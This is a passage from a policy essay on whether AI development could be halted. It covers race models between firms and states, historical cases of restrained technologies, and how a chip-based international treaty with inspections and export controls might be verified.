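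Companies can also get trapped in a race. Using a model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that adding firms makes a race faster and more dangerous, and that beyond a certain number they all race even though each expects reaching general AI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had dropped out, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". But in the same model, if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals feel less pressure and should slow down too. Firms may also want regulation for selfish reasons, since common rules would relieve them of the need to cut corners.

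Much therefore depends on whether one developer's restraint lowers the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a case in which it can. Two firms choose how fast to improve their models while safety research advances at a steady, slower speed. A disaster can happen only while the most advanced model is ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. A leader that holds back reduces the danger to everyone, at least until its rival catches up.

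When the danger is low, racing is stable and lasting restraint isn't. In a middle range both are stable, as in the stag hunt. When the danger is high enough, pacing is stable and all-out racing isn't, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. In the simplest version of the model, the middle range runs from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of a firm's top speed, α is how fast a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β is how fast they shrink as its rival improves. With α = 2 and β = 1, the range is 0.5 to 1 if safety research goes at half speed, and 0.1 to 0.2 at nine-tenths speed. When safety research is faster, firms give up less growth by keeping in step with it, so it takes less danger to make them hold back.

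Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. A company's internal models are usually ahead of those it has released, so it can speed up and keep the lead it builds before its rival finds out. In the middle range, pacing may survive only if rivals find out quickly, which is an argument for placing outside evaluators inside companies. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, where stopping is irreversible, somewhat faster detection can make things worse if firms trust each other only moderately, because each is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. Very fast detection solves this problem, but when trust is low enough, the firms race until there is a disaster.

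### The case about China

Critics of a pause often say that if democracies stopped, China would take the lead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute noted that the head of Alibaba, a Chinese company, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. Lifland quotes Amodei as writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

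The fear of losing to China is reasonable, because if general AI gave its owner a decisive military advantage, a democracy that fell behind might never catch up. In the two-player game, pausing alone would then be much worse than 0. Suppose it is worth −10 to the United States before counting the risk of catastrophe, which is 10%. If China pauses, the United States still gains 1 by pausing too, so a joint pause is as stable as before. But if China races, pausing leaves the United States 11 worse off. It should therefore pause only if it is at least 92% sure that China will, compared with 50% before. This fear is a reason to demand very good verification, but it doesn't show that a verified agreement would collapse.

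Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that the usual case for racing rests on the assumption that superintelligence would be militarily decisive. If so, they argue, a race would raise the risks of war between great powers, losing control of the AI, and undermining liberal democracy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too.

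Roussel and colleagues estimate how bad a catastrophe would have to be for self-interested states to stop racing. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. If two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, a joint pause is stable in the model once the catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above roughly 8.9 times, each state would pause even if the other raced. If one state is well ahead, it may want to pause, but the one behind may refuse because it sees a chance to overtake.

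The figure of 1.6 is low enough to be encouraging, since human extinction would surely be worse than that. The 8.9 figure is less convincing, because a state that "pauses" in this model still has an 18% chance of beating an equal that races, which is hard to reconcile with having stopped. Two of the seven authors also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. The paper cites open letters, polls, summits and new safety institutes as evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control, but none of these required a government to give up a lead.

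A shared danger gives both countries a reason to agree only if both believe it is real and can check on each other. Abraham and colleagues cite nuclear arms control as an example of enemies restraining themselves because of a shared danger, and Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests that accumulating risks could lead rivals to cooperate. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Beyond MAD?*, proposed building general AI as a joint project under the United Nations, modelled on the International Space Station, so that no country would be racing to build its own. In June 2026, the historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign of even an arms control agreement.

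Lifland's early pause is meant partly to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development, going as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down. This is much less reckless than a unilateral pause as people usually imagine it, because the United States would risk only part of its lead and could start again. But the plan depends on knowing how large that lead is, and an American government that overestimated it could discover the mistake too late.

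## Historical cases of technologies that were stopped or delayed

People have held back technologies many times without a catastrophe forcing them to. Some of these restraints lasted a few months and others have held for decades. They include voluntary pauses by scientists, national bans, and a worldwide treaty that one of its founding members secretly broke.

### Biologists who held back their own work

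In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. Some planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that gave them DNA from animal viruses. Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* calls the letter a first in the history of science. It had no legal force, but scientists seem to have complied.

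The pause in some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk. The riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules in 1976, then relaxed them within a few years as the dangers seemed smaller. In 1982, American regulators approved insulin made by genetically altered bacteria.

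This is a good precedent for a conditional pause but a poor one for prevention, because Berg and his colleagues always wanted the research to continue. Their request was also narrow. The public debate soon widened to political, social and even spiritual worries, as the Genetic Literacy Project notes, and better laboratories could not have settled those.

Other biologists have since asked for restraint much earlier in a technology's development. Many of the molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a "mirror" bacterium would have all of them reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards making one, warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise it and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might therefore spread unchecked through people, animals and plants. They asked researchers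 not to make mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, without strong evidence that the bacteria would be safe.

The scientists who asked that mirror bacteria not be made thought the organisms were at least a decade away. Scientists gave up little by agreeing, because no product or company depended on the bacteria and chemists could still make individual mirror molecules for medicine. It is too early to call this a success, since the request has not yet been tested by anyone both able and determined to make the organism.

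### Cloned and edited children

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's cell. President Clinton stopped federal funding for human cloning, and many other governments restricted it. There is still no credible report of a cloned child, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. In the early years, many people thought the restrictions were futile. The physicist Richard Seed said in 1998 that cloning was inevitable and that if he didn't do it, someone else would. In February 2001, *Wired* predicted on its cover that a human would be cloned within 12 months.

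Forecasts of human cloning have not come true, even though no binding worldwide treaty or US federal law bans it. Karpf argues in *The myth of technological inevitability* that the forecasters imagined a lone genius, when the work needs a team, a laboratory and a lot of money. Cloning Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts. A university team that tried to clone a person in secret would have had to deceive its ethics board for years, and every member would have risked their career. Private investors rarely fund such uncertain research, so governments' refusal to fund it mattered.

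Lack of funding can't be the whole explanation. The US government also withheld funding from research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in the 1970s, but British doctors produced the first IVF baby in 1978, and private American clinics soon followed because infertile couples were willing to pay. Very few people want a clone as much as those couples wanted a baby. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) concede that cloning looks like a counterexample to their view that people can't refuse powerful technologies. They reply that cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give a country any serious advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about a generation. This reply is strong, and it makes cloning weak evidence about a technology that brings immediate benefits.

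Heritable genome editing, which makes changes to an embryo's genes that the child's descendants can inherit, has been prevented less consistently. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born in 2019. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later added a specific offence to its criminal law.

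In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable genome editing. Countries would promise not to allow the birth of gene-edited children for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and could then permit particular uses after public notice and debate. Governments never adopted a binding version, so restrictions come mainly from national laws. In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited heritable editing, a few of them with exceptions, and none that expressly permitted it. In the United States, Congress has used annual spending laws since 2015 to stop the drug regulator from considering applications for it.

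There are still scientific reasons to wait, and in May 2025 three professional bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing. But in the same year an American start-up, Preventive, raised about $30 million to study whether editing embryos could be made safe. The restraint was still in place at the start of 2026, but investors had begun to challenge it. Restraint has been easier to maintain because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one.

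### Crops and reactors

For almost three decades, European governments have held back genetically modified (GM) crops, which many of their voters distrusted. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004 because enough member states blocked applications. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed its decisions. Approvals resumed, but mostly for imports. Since 2015, EU countries have been able to ban growing a GM crop without showing that it is dangerous, and most have done so. The only GM crop that European farmers grow commercially is a type of maize, mainly in Spain.

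Meanwhile, farmers in North and South America planted GM crops on a vast scale, and European farmers feed their animals millions of tonnes of imported GM soya. Europe's restrictions therefore changed what it grew but did little to stop the technology elsewhere. Those restrictions are now weakening. In December 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most GM rules.

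Italy and Germany made a bigger sacrifice by giving up nuclear power. Italians voted against it in a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990. Germany decided in 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, to close all its reactors, and closed the last ones in 2023. The United States never banned nuclear power, but safety oversight raised the cost of building a plant there tenfold, according to *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023).

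Korzekwa, who worked at AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, describes how limits on using a technology can also slow its development. Builders usually get better with practice, so each doubling of the total built cuts the cost by a constant fraction, such as 20%. American nuclear plants followed this pattern until about 1970. Then regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants and the chances to experiment, and costs rose. Costs rose much more gradually in France, which suggests that national policy accounts for a good part of the American increase.

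Nuclear power still supplies roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, and American companies are trying to reopen closed plants, partly to power AI data centres. Countries that gave it up could burn coal and gas or import electricity instead, though this was sometimes expensive and very harmful to health. The bans would have been much harder to defend if they had caused power shortages.

### A weapons ban without inspectors

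The Biological Weapons Convention followed the American renunciation that Joy admired. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme. Hughes (2007) recounts in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that Soviet scientists explored combinations of anthrax, smallpox, plague and Ebola.

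In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height, yet Western governments learned its true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Negotiators then tried to add inspections, but the Bush administration rejected their draft in 2001, partly to protect the secrets of American biotechnology companies and biodefence laboratories. (Hughes writes that the United States left the convention itself, which is a mistake.)

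Most countries have not developed biological weapons, which are slow, hard to aim and liable to infect the side that uses them. The Biological Weapons Convention worked best on governments that had little interest in the weapons. It did not stop the Soviet Union, which ran a large secret program after joining.

Nuclear weapons are a harder test of restraint because nothing else is as powerful, yet only nine countries have them today. Barnett and colleagues, who work at a company that wants to automate jobs and so have an interest in the conclusion, use nuclear weapons to argue that restraint works only when there is a good substitute. They say that countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but that many built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to limit them. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, the AI governance researcher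 Matthijs Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and finds that they abandoned most of them.

Barnett and colleagues could answer that some of these states did have a substitute. South Korea, for example, gave up its programme in the 1970s under pressure from the United States, which was also committed to defending it. That is fair, but the argument then gives less reason for pessimism, because an ally's protection can substitute for a weapon.

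The Baruch Plan of 1946, an early attempt to prevent a nuclear arms race, failed. It would have put atomic energy under an international authority, but the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars see this as a warning about plans that lock in one country's lead, because rivals can't be expected to find them fair. A halt that froze America's lead over China in AI would have the same problem. The review also finds that new technologies can briefly make radical proposals politically possible, though most still fail.

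### McKibben's examples and Hughes's objections

The environmental writer Bill McKibben used historical cases to argue that societies can reject technologies. He was writing mainly about human genetic engineering but also wanted to stop research on general AI. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, his examples were China giving up seafaring in the 1400s, Japan giving up firearms in the 1600s, and recent Western decisions to abandon the insecticide DDT, GM crops, and CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. They reply that China now has a navy, that Japan fought in the Second World War, that Americans widely grow GM crops, and that DDT and CFCs had reasonable alternatives, which general AI probably doesn't.

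China and Japan each limited the use of a technology for generations. China's Ming dynasty sent huge fleets across the Indian Ocean between 1405 and 1433, then stopped, and it banned most private overseas trade until 1567. Japan's shoguns restricted guns for some 250 years, though many villagers kept them to scare animals off their crops. For most of that time, neither country faced a foreign rival that could take advantage of it for falling behind. Japan's isolation ended after American warships arrived in 1853. These cases therefore offer little reassurance to a government that fears losing an AI race to an existing rival.

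CFCs are a better example for McKibben than the reply suggests. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, every country eventually joined, and production for most uses had ended by 2010. Substitutes made this possible, but some were not ready when the negotiations began. The chemical company DuPont had shelved its research on alternatives and resumed it when regulation looked likely, so a restriction can help produce the substitutes it depends on. The restrictions on DDT are more of a compromise, since most rich countries stopped farmers from using it but a 2001 treaty still lets governments spray it against malaria.

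Sotala and Yampolskiy report two other objections from the sociologist Hughes. He argued that outlawing a technology only moves it to other countries. That describes GM crops quite well, but not human cloning, which no country has embraced. He also thought biological weapons were a bad precedent, because no country had given up peaceful biotechnology, such as vaccine research, and none should.

In his own chapter, Hughes adds that a complete ban would block research into defences, and that new technologies may protect people from natural dangers such as pandemics and asteroids. He wanted global regulation with powerful inspectors instead. His case is convincing against Joy's proposal to give up whole fields, but weaker against a ban on one use. Biologists kept the technique that produced Dolly and gave up only using it to make children. A ban on general AI would need a similarly clear limit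 that leaves the rest of AI alone, and restrictions on computing power are an attempt to set one.

### Collections of refused technologies

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists technologies that she guesses have substantial economic value but that people have pursued much more slowly than they could have, out of concern for safety or ethics. Her examples include fracking, geoengineering, recreational drugs and human genetic engineering. Countries have mostly avoided human genetic engineering without any explicit agreement, even though it might make them more competitive. She also cites vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s.

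Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think. She also criticises the habit of treating temporary delays as worthless.

AI Impacts, where she works, then looked for cases that met a stricter definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* requires that an actor expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly fall on that actor. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three that they investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine works.

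Geoengineering here means cooling the planet, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Korzekwa reports estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. Climate scientists and activists prevented most research, and opponents then cited the lack of research as a reason for caution. The taboo on discussing it broke down quickly after Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, published a paper on the idea in 2006. The number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years.

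Challenge trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first such trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Korzekwa thinks this is partly because ethics boards are blamed when somebody dies in a trial they approved, but rarely when they delay a vaccine.

The estimates of what people gave up are very rough. AI Impacts' table lists 100,000 to a million lives lost because Covid challenge trials were not run, while Korzekwa writes more cautiously of "many thousands". Also, a benefit to the world tempts people only if someone can collect it, which Korzekwa considers the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation. A drug company that sold a vaccine two months earlier might not have earned much more, and nobody could have charged everyone for cooling the planet.

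Maas has described a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper investigation. His examples include a Soviet forerunner of the internet, nuclear-powered aircraft, and a bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller but never built, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because dangerous weapons that were built are easier to remember than those that weren't. Historians may also assume afterwards that an abandoned project could never have worked.

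That bias is real, but searching for refusals creates the opposite one. Without a matching list of failed attempts, even 160 refusals can't show how often people succeed in refusing a technology. Barnett and colleagues list a few failures: Catholic monarchs failed to contain the printing press, smugglers defeated Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and American limits on strong encryption collapsed in the 1990s. But they also chose their cases to suit their argument. A fair test would follow every serious call for restraint in some period to its outcome, which neither side has done.

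Restraint is also hard to tell from lack of interest. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but, as Grace points out, nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though nobody was trying to prevent it. A campaign against penicillin in 1930 would probably have got the credit for the delay. Some of Maas's cases have this problem. He attributes the decline of early electric cars in the United States to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but weak batteries are at least as good an explanation. He also counts as abandoned a plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit for radio communication, although the United States launched them in 1963 and lost interest once satellites worked better.

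### How general AI compares

Four features might make restraint last: low profit, facilities that are hard to hide, good substitutes and a shared moral objection. The table roughly rates the best-documented cases on each feature.

| Case | Low profit | Visible facilities | Substitutes | Moral consensus | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | At first | No | No | No | 7 months |
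| Human cloning | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes | Since 1997 |
| Heritable editing | So far | No | Mostly | Mostly | Breached in 2018 |
| GM crops in Europe | No | Yes | Yes | In some countries | Since 1998, partly |
| Biological weapons | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Since 1975, with a huge breach |
| Nuclear power in Italy | No | Yes | Yes | No | Since 1987 |
| CFCs | No | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Since 1987 |
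| **General AI** | **No** | **For now** | **Partly** | **Not yet** | |

Every restraint that lasted for decades applied to a technology that had substitutes. The technology did not have to be unprofitable, since Italy gave up a valuable source of electricity. Visibility seems to matter most when somebody badly wants the technology. Hardly anyone wanted to clone a child, so it mattered little that a clinic would be easy to hide, but concealment mattered more with biological weapons because the Soviet Union wanted them. These patterns are only tentative because there are so few cases.

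Maas notes that past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way. Of the conditions that favored restraint, this is the one general AI is furthest from meeting. A half-finished atomic bomb is useless, but an AI developer can sell each model while working on the next.

Whether a substitute exists depends on what the buyer wants. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes a plan that would let people keep using existing AI systems, which already do a great deal, and companies could presumably still build specialised tools for medicine or engineering. Barnett and colleagues reply that tools that assist workers will lose to machines that replace workers, because a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without anyone present. They may be right that the machines are more productive, but a substitute only has to be good enough for people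 to accept the loss, as coal and gas were in Italy. An army is unlikely to accept a substitute if it expects its enemy to have general AI.

Frontier AI development is visible at present because it needs so many chips. Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that the narrow supply chain for these chips gives governments significant leverage. This advantage may not last, because the computation needed to reach a given capability has historically fallen threefold each year, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). If that continued, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years. Even a large data centre reveals less about its use than a reactor does because, as Korzekwa points out, training an AI may look much like updating a search engine.

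Some people object to superintelligence on moral grounds, but with nothing like the revulsion that greeted He Jiankui. Most people regard building AI as a respectable job. Korzekwa thinks norms worked against geoengineering partly because the field was so small, whereas AI already has a large body of research and many people who have staked their careers on it. A disaster could change attitudes quickly, as Chernobyl did in Italy, though it is hard to predict what the public would conclude from one.

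Restraint could be easier with general AI because a catastrophe would also harm its developers, whereas AI Impacts looked for cases where the harm fell on other people. Grace argues that if developers came to believe such a catastrophe was likely, they would see no value in the technology and so would have no temptation to resist.

The same danger would make failures of restraint much more harmful. The birth of three edited children didn't end the restraint on heritable editing, and one extra nuclear plant adds only a little to the total risk. But a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, and Korzekwa warns that in that case, rules as successful as those on nuclear power wouldn't be enough.

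## Whether a halt could be enforced through chips and inspection

Any halt needs a way to catch cheats, and most proposals rely on controlling advanced chips, because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to make them. Two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. These figures come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published in November 2025 by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants a halt.

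Large training sites are easy to spot. An H100, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of computing power, draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can see the substations and transmission lines required to supply that much power, and can detect the heat the chips give off.

An older fear was that general AI would be easy to hide. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, this fear led the economist James Miller to warn that most countries might break a treaty against general AI. The fear could become reasonable again if researchers find methods that need few chips.

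### A draft treaty, step by step

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would first form an executive council that acts only when both agree, with a technical body under it to coordinate inspections. They would then press all other countries to join. MIRI's researchers estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Taiwan could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

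Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, but could not use more than 10²³ operations to train them further. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

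The main limit is low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times as much computation as the limit allows, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded it. MIRI's researchers chose this limit partly because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and partly to leave a margin for better training methods.

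Governments would have to know where the chips are to enforce the limits. Anyone with more than 16 H100s or the equivalent (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them at a declared, monitored site. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach 10²⁴ operations, and the draft's estimate of when governments would have found them.

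| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Target for finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

This timetable is ambitious, and the treaty's legal text is stricter, giving members 120 days to bring in every cluster above the limit. MIRI's researchers think sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000. They expect clusters with fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

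Controlling chips would not be enough, because better methods let developers do more with the same hardware. The draft would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on faster AI chips and on training across many scattered sites. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, could continue. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Monitoring researchers at the leading AI companies may be feasible, since MIRI estimates there are only about 5,000 of them, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

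A member that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. However, the executive council would have to approve it unanimously, so while the United States and China were the council's only members, either could block an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious weakness in a treaty between countries that don't trust each other. A refusal would look very suspicious, and each country would still have its own spies and satellites, but this might not be enough to establish whether the site existed.

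Treaty members would refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to countries that stayed out. If one of those countries tried to build superintelligence, members could move from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, to military strikes on data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. These threats might work against a small country but are much less believable against a nuclear power, so the treaty depends on the strongest countries wanting to keep it.

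MIRI's researchers know that governments are not ready for the full treaty, so they propose reaching it gradually. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. They would then exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems each year and warn each other of large training runs. The full treaty would begin only after they had negotiated the limits and tested ways of checking them. Arms control has often developed like this, but the researchers also warn in their draft that enforcement gets harder the longer governments wait.

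### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for governments to check each other's compliance, assuming that a violator might spend billions of dollars to avoid detection. Scher and Thiergart both gave MIRI addresses, and Scher later co-wrote the draft treaty. The table gives their estimates of how long some of the main methods would take to develop.

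| Method | What it would detect or prevent | Time needed, as of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at declared sites | Missing or extra chips | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | New data centres, but not what they do | Under 1 year |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Large training runs | Under 1 year |
| Comparing power use with a known pattern | A change from approved work | Under 2 years |
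| Chips that report their location | Chips that someone has moved | 2–4 years |
| Re-running parts of a declared job | False reports about what chips did | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors beside the AI chips | Forbidden work, which they could also block | 2–5 years |

Slowing the links between groups of chips looks especially promising because it needs little new technology. During training, thousands of chips must constantly share their adjustments to the model, whereas a much smaller group can answer a user's question on its own and send out only text. Inspectors could therefore insist on groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones to everything outside. Checking this would require cameras and site visits, but not access to the company's code. The method could fail if engineers learn to train models with much less communication between chips, and it would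 hinder some permitted uses, such as generating video.

Inspectors could also audit a site's computing time. If the owner can prove what the chips were doing for nearly all of a month, too little time may be left for a forbidden run. At the chip speeds that the MIRI draft assumes, 10²⁴ operations take one H100 about 280,000 hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so its owner would have to account for more than 96% of them. With 100,000 chips, the share rises to more than 99.6%. This standard is very demanding, especially since chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, which makes the records harder to check.

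The longer estimates assume that someone is developing the technology. MIRI's researchers knew of no significant progress on secure chips by late 2025 and still expected them to take another two to five years. But Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors' access can often make up for missing technology. An inspector who can enter the building, count the chips and read the code has much less need for a secure processor. A halt could therefore begin before better tools exist, though governments would find such inspections very intrusive, since the code might be among their most valuable secrets.

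AI inspectors might one day make verification less intrusive. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a proposal by Carl Shulman for machines that could see everything but report only treaty violations. Scher and Thiergart consider a similar idea, though it would require AI that both governments trusted. For now, whistleblowers are probably more useful, and the draft treaty would offer them asylum.

### How quickly a fixed limit loosens

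A limit on operations restricts what AI can do only indirectly. Suppose that better methods divide the operations needed for a given ability by *r* each year. A task that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only 10²⁴ after *t* years, where

t = log(10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁴) ÷ log r = log 100 ÷ log r

If methods improve threefold a year, this takes about 4.2 years. If they improve only 1.3-fold, it takes about 17.6 years.

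| Yearly improvement | Years until a 10²⁶ task needs only 10²⁴ | What 10²⁴ operations can do after 5 years, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 17.6 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2-fold | 6.6 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ |

The MIRI draft takes its threefold estimate from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a March 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. They estimated, with a wide margin of error, that the computation needed for a given performance halves every 5 to 14 months, so a hundredfold reduction could take about three to eight years. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

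The estimate of threefold progress a year also relies on data from a time when people did nearly all the research. AI now does a growing share of it, so without a halt the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. A treaty that also restricted research would presumably slow progress. If progress fell from threefold to 1.3-fold a year, the limit would last about 13 years longer.

AI-led research makes those restrictions harder to enforce. A secret project that leaves most of its experiments to AI needs fewer human experts, so inspectors have fewer people to interview and fewer people might reveal it. MIRI's researchers wrote in 2025 that running existing models did not obviously seem enough to advance AI much, so they concentrated on monitoring training. That assumption now looks out of date, so inspectors would also have to check what existing models were being used for. The researchers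 expected this to be more invasive and, as models improved, perhaps impossible.

Copies of existing models are another gap. A model of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so someone with a stolen or downloaded copy could run it on the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored. The treaty would limit how much further they could train the model, but in practice nobody would know what they were asking it to do. A halt would therefore work much better if it began before any model that was very good at AI research leaked.

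### What export controls have achieved

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China to hold back Chinese AI, though it has changed the rules several times. The controls were meant to keep America ahead, not to halt AI, but they are the closest thing to a real test of whether AI development can be controlled through chips.

Export controls have had a large effect on China's AI hardware. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to study a site in Inner Mongolia belonging to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. The site is one of the largest AI data centres in China, with up to 286 megawatts for AI computing. It has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, and will probably stay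 far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei's chips are inferior, which Cottier and Bye attribute to the export controls. Their study also shows that outsiders can find and measure a site this big without visiting it.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will supply about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and they are slower. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because of export controls.

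Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these figures suggest. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead at about seven months, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that it could reach nine. With 25 times less computing power and no other help, Chinese developers would need almost three years to make up the difference if methods improved threefold a year.

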